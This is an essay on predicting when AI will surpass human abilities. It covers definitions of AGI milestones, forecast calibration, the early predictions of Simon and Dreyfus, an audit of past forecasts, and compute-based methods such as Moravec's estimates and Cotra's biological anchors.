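# Predicting When Machines Will Surpass Human Abilities: Whether It Is Desirable and What Can Justify It

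## What is being predicted, and how a prediction can be judged

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do work that people do with their minds. Since the 1950s, AI researchers and many outsiders have predicted dates by which such machines will outdo people. Governments, investors and companies now plan around these dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organization RAND, describes how expert forecasts moved within about five years from mid-century to much earlier dates, while the methods behind them remained new and largely untested.

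Any such forecast can be judged on whether the evidence supports it and on whether making and publishing it does good or harm. An answer to one question does not settle the other. Suppose an analyst publishes excellent evidence that a company could build a dangerous system within two years. If every rival then hurries and skips its safety tests, publishing the forecast did harm even though it was sound. A poorly supported forecast can also do good. A minister might act on little more than a guess that such a system is five years away, and hire engineers who can test AI. Even if the system takes thirty years to arrive, the guess will have done good if those engineers find serious faults in the ordinary software of the day.

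Whether it is desirable to make a forecast depends partly on whether the forecast can be justified, because many of its benefits depend on its being roughly right. A company that retrains its staff for 2030 gains little if the change comes in 2060.

### The milestones

Forecasters are often predicting different events. The most common name for the goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across most kinds of intellectual work, but more precise definitions differ. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in terms of "most economically valuable work". Sarma and colleagues point out that this leaves open which tasks qualify and how many make "most". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive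 tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard. It divides that adult's mental abilities into ten, including reasoning, mathematics and long-term memory storage, each worth a tenth of the total score, and defines AGI as a score of 100%.

Google DeepMind researchers have also proposed a scale, summarized in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). A "competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "expert" one at the 90th and a "virtuoso" one at the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. A forecast of "AGI by 2030" means little unless the forecaster specifies which of these levels counts as AGI.

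Surveys of AI researchers use two stricter terms. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines high-level machine intelligence as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labor is achieved when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Because both include cost, a robot that wires a house for a million dollars would not qualify. Both also include physical work, which Hendrycks and colleagues leave out.

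Superintelligence usually means an AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. Genewein and colleagues define it more concretely, as an AI that would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time. Other forecasters predict something narrower, a superhuman AI researcher, which is an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.

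The choice of milestone can move a predicted date by decades. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, researchers surveyed in late 2024 gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance by 2042 and full automation of labor an even chance only by 2098. The gap is odd because the first milestone concerns tasks and the second occupations, and an occupation is little more than a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in the previous round and do not know what causes it. Part of the 56-year difference may come from how respondents read the questions rather than from what they expect of machines.

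### Capability, deployment and social effect

Two people who agree on the milestone may still be waiting for different things. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages:

- capability, when a system with the ability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it;
- deployment, when widely used products or workflows include it;
- social effect, when it measurably changes productivity, employment, security or relations between states.

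A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on employment before 2045 can therefore both be right.

The time from one stage to the next is uncertain. American manufacturers adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across whole sectors. Software spreads faster; ChatGPT, for example, had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI might help deploy itself, so past delays are a rough guide at best.

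Most forecasts by AI researchers concern capability. Grace and colleagues told their respondents to think of "feasibility, not adoption". Google DeepMind's scale also leaves out deployment because, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains, legal, ethical and safety concerns can keep a system out of use whatever it can do.

For policy, the stage being predicted matters as much as the year. A government can wait until labor statistics change to adjust its training schemes, but it cannot sensibly wait until a system that helps people attack power grids is widely used to guard against it, because one user may be enough. In a November 2026 post on the blog thezvi, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists further events that people have in mind when they discuss AI "timelines", including AI having taken over AI research, the point after which human decisions no longer alter the course of events, a visible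 takeover by AI, and human extinction. These events could be months or decades apart.

### Whether there is a single moment to predict

AI improves unevenly. In parts of mathematics it already exceeds people. Genewein and colleagues list among its results a proof that solutions to one form of the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time, and faster methods for multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers on which much of computing relies. But *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers complete in hours or days.

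Researchers call such a profile "jagged". In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues measured an earlier example, OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored 57% overall, with full marks for mathematics and none for long-term memory storage. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5, but a single total can still hide a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia that severely limits its use.

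The public seems to expect this unevenness to last. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the AI company Anthropic, found that 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

If abilities stay this uneven, "the moment when AI surpasses humans" may not refer to anything. Sarma and colleagues set out the objection that there is no single quantity to track and no agreed way to combine the separate ones. A system that outperforms people in 80% of fields could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and denies that human cognition is general in any meaningful way, which would make it a strange standard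 for generality.

Researchers disagree about whether AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news article, reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers that defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said that it already exists, while 52% thought that reaching it requires a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, but everyone in it had the same definition and access to much the same public evidence.

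The strictest milestones, at least, can have definite dates even if machines surpass people at different tasks in different years. If we listed every task people do by the year in which machines first do it better, "most tasks" would refer to the middle of the list and "all tasks" to the last entry. Both years exist provided that machines eventually overtake people on everything. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that a jagged system fails a standard that requires parity across the whole range of abilities.

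But the "all tasks" date depends entirely on the last task at which machines surpass people. That task may be unimportant, and AI could transform or endanger a society long before then. Success at other tasks also gives little indication of how far off the last one is. Another difficulty is that people become more capable as their tools improve. At the extreme, they could match any superintelligence by building one and using it, so Genewein and colleagues limit their imagined experts to the technology of 2010.

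Mowshowitz argues, more practically, that although AI will not begin to improve itself in earnest at an exact minute, it is useful to speak of a point after which the process has clearly begun. That seems right for planning, but it makes disputes over whether a forecast came true more likely. The objection applies mostly to loosely worded forecasts and hardly at all to a forecast that a machine will pass a specified test by a specified year.

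### Dates, probabilities and calibration

The simplest forecast is a single date, such as 2040, but it does not show how confident the forecaster is. A range, such as 2030 to 2060, is better, but it is incomplete without the probability that the event will fall within it. A full probability distribution divides 100% among all future years and the possibility that the event never happens. Its median is the year by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened.

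The median of a forecast can leave out a lot of information. For example, two imaginary forecasters, Ana and Ben, might each give the probability that a milestone will have arrived by the end of three different years.

| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Ben | 30% | 50% | 65% |

Ana and Ben both give a median of 2040, but Ben thinks arrival by 2030 is three times as likely as Ana does. He also gives a 35% chance that the milestone comes after 2060 or never, compared with her 10%. A government deciding whether to prepare this year should care more about the first column than about the shared median. Writing about AI, Genewein and colleagues similarly point out that when growth compounds, small errors in the rate lead to large errors in the date, so a median may be of little use to a decision-maker.

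A single outcome is not enough to check a probability. If the milestone has not come by 2030, Ana and Ben both allowed for that. Over many forecasts, an observer can check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 100 separate events a 70% chance each, about 70 of them happen. Calibration is the basic test of a forecaster, but it does not measure every part of skill. Someone who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated but does not help people decide which days to carry an umbrella.

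AGI can arrive only once, so forecasters can't build a track record on it as they can with daily weather forecasts. By the usual definitions it has not arrived yet, so no one has a record of predicting it at all. Even its arrival would be limited evidence about who forecasts better. In the example above, arrival by 2030 would favor Ben over Ana by 30 to 10, or three to one. Non-arrival by then would favor Ana by 90 to 70, which is only slightly more than even.

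A forecaster's record on other questions is only a partial substitute for a record on this one, because someone who predicts next year's AI test scores very well may still not be good at predicting events decades away. Sarma and colleagues also note that AI researchers know the technology but have no special training in forecasting, that the reverse is true of practiced forecasters, and that there is no data on which group to trust more.

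Forecasts are also harder to score when they are conditional. Grace and colleagues asked respondents when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, assuming that science continues without major negative disruption. If governments halted AI development, a missed date would not refute these forecasts. Without a direct record of accuracy, readers have to judge a forecast largely by the reasons behind it.

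### Grounds, benefits and harms

Those reasons vary widely. AI's founders relied mostly on their own sense of how the work was going. Later writers compared the calculating power of computers with estimates for the human brain. Skeptics pointed to the record of failed predictions and used it as a reference class, a set of similar past cases that supplies a starting probability. Surveys collect the opinions of AI researchers. Tournament organizers turn to superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on other questions. Some analysts measure a trend, such as the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and extend it. Others build explicit models of how AI might speed up its own development. Employees of AI companies know about systems that the public has not seen.

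Supporters of forecasting say that even a rough date gives governments and workers time to prepare and helps safety researchers decide which problems are urgent. They say that a shared timetable lets organizations coordinate their plans, and that writing down probabilities exposes hidden assumptions. A warning may also prompt people to prevent what it describes. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) adds a legal benefit, since liability for damage often depends on whether someone could have foreseen it. Most of the paper's examples, however, concern the behavior of particular systems, not the arrival of a milestone.

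The alleged harms are just as varied. A forecast of early success can attract money and talent that help make it come true. A distant date can make people complacent. An exact year can imply knowledge that nobody has and lead planners to base all their plans on it. Companies that sell AI may gain from bold forecasts whether or not the evidence supports them. Each missed date also makes the next warning easier to ignore, even if that warning deserves attention.

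## Early predictions by AI's founders and how they fared

The best-known AI predictions to miss their dates came from Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, and Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first AI programs with him. On 14 November 1957, Simon delivered their joint talk at a banquet of operations researchers, who apply mathematics to organizations' decisions. The talk, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), contained four predictions for the next ten years.

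| Prediction for 1967 | Ground in 1957 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Several programs knew the rudiments of chess, and one played fair checkers | IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the strongest human player, in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | A program found proofs of theorems in logic | A program solved the Robbins problem, open for some 60 years, in 1996 |
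| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | A computer at the University of Illinois composed music in an old style | No agreed date |
| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or qualitative statements about them | The logic program also helped to predict how people solve problems | No agreed date |

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints passages in which Simon bases the predictions on these programs and on "the speed with which research in this field is progressing". The programs used heuristics, rules of thumb that shorten a search without guaranteeing an answer. Simon warned his audience that there were still very few successful examples, and the problems they solved were small. One program learned to tell the letter O from the letter A.

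These programs were good evidence that heuristics could work, but they were little help in estimating how long the rest would take. That estimate required knowing how fast chess programs were improving and how far they were from the champion's level, and Simon and Newell knew neither. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), quotes a 1955 paper in which Newell called his own proposals for a chess program so complicated that nobody could predict whether they would work. In October 1960, the program that Newell and Simon had helped to write lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

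Only the first two predictions are definite enough to score, and both came true about thirty years late, though even this is debatable. Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, points out that Deep Blue's match was not for an official title and that the program that solved the Robbins problem did not itself come up with the theorem.

When a colleague asked Simon for the source of the chess prediction, he replied that the four predictions were "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that he would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, 1998). He had a point about the direction of progress. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, psychologists and mathematicians had criticized the talk heavily, but machines eventually did much of what it described. However, the machine chess champion he predicted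 by 1967 took four times as long to arrive as he had said.

### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's other famous prediction, usually dated to 1965, was that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), in a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, traces it to 1960. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985, and machines could not do all human work by either date.

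Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like human-level AI, because the same passage says people would keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some problem solving and face-to-face services. But people can have a comparative advantage without being better than machines at anything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing one, because her time is worth more in the operating theater. Likewise, people could keep their jobs even if machines were able to do all of them. The context therefore softens Simon's forecast of the social effect, but not his claim about what machines would be able to do.

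Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, had been more careful in 1950. He proposed a test in which a judge exchanges written messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, summarize his prediction as a 30% pass rate by 2000. No program is known to have achieved that by then, so Turing was also too optimistic, but he had allowed fifty years instead of ten and predicted a measurable result.

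The optimists were not typical of their field. Muehlhauser found that most early AI papers contain no dated predictions. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, about 27% expected computers to show adult human intelligence within 20 years, but 42% said it would take more than 50. Some of the most extreme quotations are also doubtful. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article contains obvious errors, including the wrong first name for Turing.

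### Dreyfus's objection

Dreyfus saw the same sequence in chess, theorem proving and translation: researchers succeeded early with simple tasks, made bold forecasts and then got stuck. Translation was the most expensive case. After researchers built a mechanical dictionary in 1954, five government agencies spent about $16 million over ten years, but computers still could not reliably choose the right word from context.

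Dreyfus thought that the early successes all came on tasks that a machine can do by "counting out", which means listing the possibilities and checking them one by one. Chess has far too many possibilities for that. A good player first notices that one part of the board looks promising or dangerous, and counts out moves only from there. He argued that this noticing is not a very fast, unconscious kind of counting. If it were, the player would have no reason to switch to slow, conscious counting halfway through. He added that people also tolerate ambiguity and pick out what is essential, and that they need these abilities to understand a sentence or tackle a badly defined problem.

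If Dreyfus was right about this, getting better at counting out would not bring a machine any closer to the other abilities. Two AI researchers had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by that definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon.

As an objection to the ten-year dates, this seems to me to succeed, and it does not depend on whether AI is possible.

 

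Simon needed the hard tasks to be larger versions of the easy ones, and he offered no evidence that they were.

Dreyfus then made negative predictions of his own. He sorted intelligent activities into four classes and held that digital computers could do nothing with one of them, which included translating natural language and recognizing varied or distorted patterns. He expected computers to achieve only a little in another class, which included chess, Go and the harder kinds of mathematical proof. He wrote that the limit of what they could do "may be near".

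Most of this turned out to be wrong. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported that a chess program had beaten Dreyfus while his paper was in press. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) list later counterexamples in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. By the time they wrote, computers could beat every human at chess, translate most passages understandably and win *Jeopardy!*, a quiz full of ambiguous language.

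Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, identified one reason for these failures in advance. Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the tiny machines of the 1950s and early 1960s, without asking what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. One of the chess programs he dismissed ran on the IBM 704. Muehlhauser cites an estimate that a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times as fast as that computer.

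Still, Muehlhauser judges Dreyfus's criticisms of the methods of the 1960s largely correct, and notes that by "digital computer" Dreyfus often meant a computer programmed with those methods. Dreyfus also quoted a suggestion by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that tasks such as translation might need a machine in which no single component has a simple, easily described function. Modern neural networks fit that description well, but they run on digital computers. Even if Dreyfus meant only computers programmed with 1960s methods, he was wrong about chess, since Deep Blue won largely by counting out moves at enormous speed.

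Simon had taken a few years of quick progress as a sign that AI was near its goal. Dreyfus also made this mistake in reverse, taking a few years of slow progress as a sign that AI was near its limit.

### Whether anyone could have known better

Armstrong and colleagues think that a sensible outsider in the 1950s would have trusted the founders. Some had designed computers or programming languages, so they had practical experience of what machines could do. Computers were already doing calculations that had required highly skilled people. Nobody yet knew that tasks people find easy, such as understanding speech, would be harder to program than many that people find difficult. Dreyfus, by contrast, was a philosopher with no background in AI.

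Muehlhauser is less forgiving. He guesses that with more than 40 hours of study he would have sided with skeptics such as Shannon, who said in the early 1960s that machines smarter than people were a long way off. He admits he cannot be sure, because he already knows what happened.

An outsider could at least have asked the founders how fast their programs were improving, a question that chess researchers could eventually answer. By 1989 chess programs had improved steadily for two decades, and people who extended the trend, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, predicted almost exactly when a machine would beat the world champion. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contrasts them with 43 participants in that year's computer chess championship. Only one of the 43 named 1997, the year it happened. Twenty-eight named later years, eleven of them 2010 or after, and one said "never".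 Extending the trend gave a better forecast than the specialists who built the programs did, though chess is unusual in having such a clear measure of strength.

### An audit of 95 predictions

People may remember Simon's predictions because they failed, so they could be a poor guide to AI predictions in general. Armstrong and Sotala looked at a larger collection of 257 predictions about AI, which researchers at the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI) had gathered from the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

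To compare the predictions, Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, so "2030 to 2050" would become 2040. If a prediction gave a year with a 50% probability, he used that year, and for a group of experts he used the median answer. Some predictions dated only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, and he kept those dates unchanged. He had to interpret phrases such as "within thirty years", which can mean either a range or a deadline.

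The resulting dates disagreed widely, often by fifty years. Forecasters most often predicted that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, as they did in 21 of the 62 predictions labeled "expert" and 13 of the 33 labeled "non-expert". Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else. They had expected this because experts judge best when they quickly learn whether they were right, and AI forecasters do not. They also tested a popular joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. The joke has little support, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

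I. J. Good, a British mathematician and former codebreaker, repeatedly predicted that a useful artificial brain was roughly two decades away. In 1959 he guessed it would take about 20 years. In 1962 he named 1978, 16 years away, and in 1970 he named 1994, 24 years away. A forecaster who keeps saying "about twenty years" can make the work seem urgent without much risk of being proved wrong soon.

The comparison between experts and non-experts, however, rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet did not record who was an expert. It had a column for predictions based on "expert authority", meaning that the forecaster had relied on expert intuition instead of, say, a model. The number of predictions with that label, 62, matched the supposed number of experts. Five people, including Good and Kurzweil, appeared in both groups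 because they had given reasons for some predictions but not others. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column, but they had already repeated the claim in their 2014 paper.

Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
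| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers, like futurists, are more optimistic than other AI researchers, perhaps because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. But the table does not show which group is more accurate, and Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The wide disagreement and the cluster both remain after the correction, though nearly two-thirds of the predictions lie outside the cluster.

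Another of the audit's findings is weaker evidence than it appears. Armstrong and Sotala thought it damning that 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed the same pattern as the rest. But only predictions dated before 2012 could have failed by then, so the failed group was bound to consist of fairly short-range forecasts. It could not include, for example, a 1970 prediction that AI would take a century.

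The sample is also narrow. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in an edited version of the collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, or one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. People who think AI is far away have less reason to publish a date. The audit therefore does not provide a good basis for estimating how wrong predicted dates usually are, though it is still a good reason to distrust any date given without supporting evidence or argument.

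### Whether the promises led to the funding cuts

Many people believe the founders' promises damaged their field. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill published a critical report on AI, and the British government used it to justify ending support for AI research at all but two universities. Around the same time DARPA, the US military's research agency, reduced its AI funding. Historians often call this period the first "AI winter".

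The promises probably made the results look worse. Dreyfus had measured the field against its own researchers' forecasts, and a funder could do the same. Researchers came to fear the effects of high expectations. In 1984 the AI scientist Drew McDermott warned a panel of colleagues that excessive expectations could end in disaster, and urged them to discipline themselves and educate the public.

But several of the cuts have simpler explanations. The US government canceled its translation projects after a 1966 committee found that no machine could translate general scientific text or would be able to soon. The agencies had paid for a tool they never received, so they would have had reason to stop even if nobody had promised it by a particular year. Funding for neural networks dried up after Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that simple versions had serious limits. And Congress had told DARPA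 to fund research with a direct military purpose, which hurt basic research regardless of its results.

The dates do not fit the story very well either. The deadline for Simon's chess prediction had passed more than five years before Lighthill's report, while the deadline for his claim about "any work" was still at least seven years away. Funding may not even have fallen overall. According to one of the histories Muehlhauser consulted, hopes for practical applications kept total funding up in the 1970s, and 1975 to 1985 were boom years.

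Scarce money may also have caused some of the exaggeration. Patrick Winston of MIT recalled in 1982 that when funding was hard to get, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Researchers who made more modest claims might have avoided a harsh review, but they might also have received less funding.

Weak results therefore seem to be the main cause of the cuts to translation and neural networks. In Britain, the effects of weak results and inflated expectations are harder to separate. Muehlhauser did not study funding levels. A proper test of whether inflated expectations led to cuts would compare AI with fields that had equally disappointing results but had promised less.

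Some people used early forecasts well. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily important thinking on their own until 1980. He proposed spending about five years developing systems in which people and computers would work together, leaving 15 years to use them. He added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". His plan made sense for any of those numbers, because such systems would be useful until machines could do the work alone.

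The missed dates also made AI researchers reluctant to name new ones. The collection used for the audit contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. Two came from the roboticist Hans Moravec and one from the AI scientist David Waltz, and both men based their dates on the growth of computing power.

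## Working out a date from computing power and past failures

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec started with the retina, because researchers understood its computations better than those of any other part of the brain. He estimated how fast a computer would have to be to do the retina's work, then scaled this up to the whole brain and got about ten trillion (10¹³) operations per second. Extending the trend in computer speeds, he predicted that supercomputers would be this fast by about 2010, and he took that as the date for human-level AI.

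This method is appealing partly because large errors in estimating the brain's computing power change the predicted date little. If computers double in speed every 18 months, an estimate that is ten times too low makes the date only five years too early. Computer speed also grew unusually steadily, partly because chipmakers planned their work around Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

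Supercomputers reached the speed Moravec had estimated before 2010, but nobody had a program that could make one think like a person. In 1999, he had already moved his predicted date to 2040.

Kurzweil reasoned in much the same way and arrived at the late 2020s. In his 2024 book he still expects human-level AI by 2029, and by 2045 the "Singularity", when AI surpasses people in every domain. Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, objects that Kurzweil treats acceleration almost as an article of faith and neglects the physical and energy limits that could slow it. The warning is fair, but such limits don't explain Moravec's failure, since the hardware trend held. Kurzweil predicted the chess result so well by extending a trend in how strongly the programs played. Computer speed, by contrast, is only one ingredient of intelligence, and neither man knew how much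 intelligence a given speed would produce. Kurzweil's 2029 date could still prove right, but that would support his calculation only if the machine needed roughly the computing power he had assumed.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risks, wanted a better-supported date to guide its grants and asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra to estimate one. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the funder had $20 billion, and Cotra's 2020 draft was 169 pages long.

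Her milestone was transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. More precisely, the software had to be able to speed up world economic growth about tenfold, to 20% or 30% a year.

Moravec had asked how fast a computer must run to do what a brain does. But modern AI systems are neural networks, which developers must first train. During training, computers process huge amounts of data and adjust the network's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behavior. This takes far more calculation than answering a question does. Cotra therefore asked how much calculation it would take to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020, and when somebody could afford it.

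Nobody had trained such a system, so she looked for biological quantities that might approximate the computation its training would take. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a 2022 summary by a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes six of these "anchors". All but the evolution anchor start from an estimate of how many operations the human brain performs per second.

| Anchor | What the training resembles | Median number of operations | Weight |
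|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain growing up, from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, quick feedback | A network with the brain's processing power, with feedback after 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 15% |
| Neural network, medium feedback | The same, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, slow feedback | The same, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
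| Genome | A network with the brain's processing power, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six anchors are much too low. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations. The lowest anchor is a hundred thousand times that number, and the highest is ten trillion times the lowest.

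The evolution anchor seems implausibly high, and the lifetime anchor implausibly low. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that each calculated about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. But evolution is a blind search, and engineers should need far less computation. The lifetime anchor's raw figure of about 10²⁷ implied a substantial chance that the computing power behind AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, was already enough for transformative AI. Engineers also rarely match nature's efficiency. Cotra raised the figure to 10²⁸ and gave the anchor little weight.

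Cotra gave most of the weight to the three neural network anchors, which differ only in how long a system must work before its trainers can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. A system that guesses the next word in a sentence gets feedback at once, while one that runs a company might wait months. The longer the wait, the more experience the training has to include. Cotra considered the length of this wait her largest source of uncertainty.

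To turn the anchors into dates, she projected three trends:

- The price of a given amount of calculation halves about every 2.5 years, until it has fallen by a factor of a million.
- Better algorithms halve the calculation needed for the same result every two to three years.
- The largest training run costs about $1 billion in 2025. Spending then doubles every two years, up to 1% of the gross domestic product of the largest national economy, a limit she based on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

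Together these gave a probability of about 8% that the training would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than she had.

In 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040. Some AI test scores had risen faster than forecasters expected, but she had also changed the milestone. She had pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, but now thought that one able to automate most AI research would be enough, because it could quickly help to build the rest. Part of the ten-year change therefore reflects an easier milestone rather than faster progress.

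### Whether the brain is a useful guide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in a 2021 essay that calculations of this kind cannot work. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI would arrive in the year engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy too differently for that comparison to mean anything, and he saw no reason to think they use computation any more similarly.

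According to Yudkowsky, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need given what they know. Only the first has a trend that is easy to extend. Cotra had treated growing knowledge as a steady reduction in the computing power that a fixed method needs. Yudkowsky tested this assumption against the past. At about her rate, algorithms would have become roughly fifty times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Researchers should then have been able to match any AI achievement of 2021 using the methods of 2006 and fifty times the computing power it took in 2021. He thought this absurd, because in 2006 nobody knew how to get much better results by making neural networks larger.

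He also expected Cotra's figures to be too high. Developers look for the cheapest method that works, so he thought that by 2040 they would have found something better than training a 300-trillion-parameter network with slightly improved 2020 techniques.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Cotra's report already allowed for this. The anchors describe one very expensive way to build transformative AI. By the time anyone can afford it, someone will probably have built the system that way or a cheaper way, so the calculation gives a rough upper limit on the date. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful.

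The limit holds only if the expensive method would work at all. Yudkowsky suspected a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond the level of GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to a scaled-up GPT, with decades of further innovation, probably would work. Events since then favor Karnofsky. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), AI has improved mainly because companies built giant data centers, and no radically different approach has replaced neural networks.

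But if, as Karnofsky replies, methods that need less computing power make the calculated dates too late, his median and Cotra's should have been earlier than 2052. Hers was about the same, and his was around 2060. Cotra thought that other obstacles, such as missing data or regulation, might roughly cancel the effect of these methods. Karnofsky also chose a later date because he thought that a claim this large carries a burden of proof. Both adjustments may be reasonable, but they don't come from the calculation.

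Yudkowsky was also suspicious of the thirty-year gap between the report and its median forecast. According to a rule he credits to the writer Charles Platt, every AI forecast puts strong AI thirty years away. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts do not follow the rule closely, and that several people he knew had medians of 15 years or less after reading the report. He also defended Moravec, whose forecast he gives as 2010 to 2020. If transformative AI arrives by 2040, that forecast will have been much better than the usual view in 1988 that the subject could be ignored. This is only weak support for Moravec's method, since any guess of "a few decades" would have done about as well.

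### How the inputs look in 2026

Astral Codex Ten checks Cotra's trends against several years of later data from Epoch AI and finds that she came close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. A group of superforecasters did much worse on spending. In 2022, they expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million.

Her large error was to assume that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when they became about three times as efficient each year. The effective computing power behind the largest training runs, which combines hardware, spending and algorithms, grew by a factor of 10.7 a year rather than the 3.6 she had projected.

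To see why this matters so much, suppose that training the system takes R operations, that the largest training run so far used C, and that effective computing power grows g-fold every year. The wait in years is then

T = log(R/C) / log(g)

If computation grows 3.6 times a year, getting from GPT-3's 10²³ operations in 2020 to the medium-feedback anchor of 3 × 10³⁴ takes about 21 years, until 2041. At 10.7 times a year, it takes about 11 years, until 2031. (Cotra's own median was later than 2041 partly because she expected growth to slow.) Making the target ten times as large adds less than two years, even at the slower rate. The date is therefore more sensitive to mistakes about the growth rate, which lengthen or shorten the whole wait, than to mistakes about the brain, which move the date by a few years.

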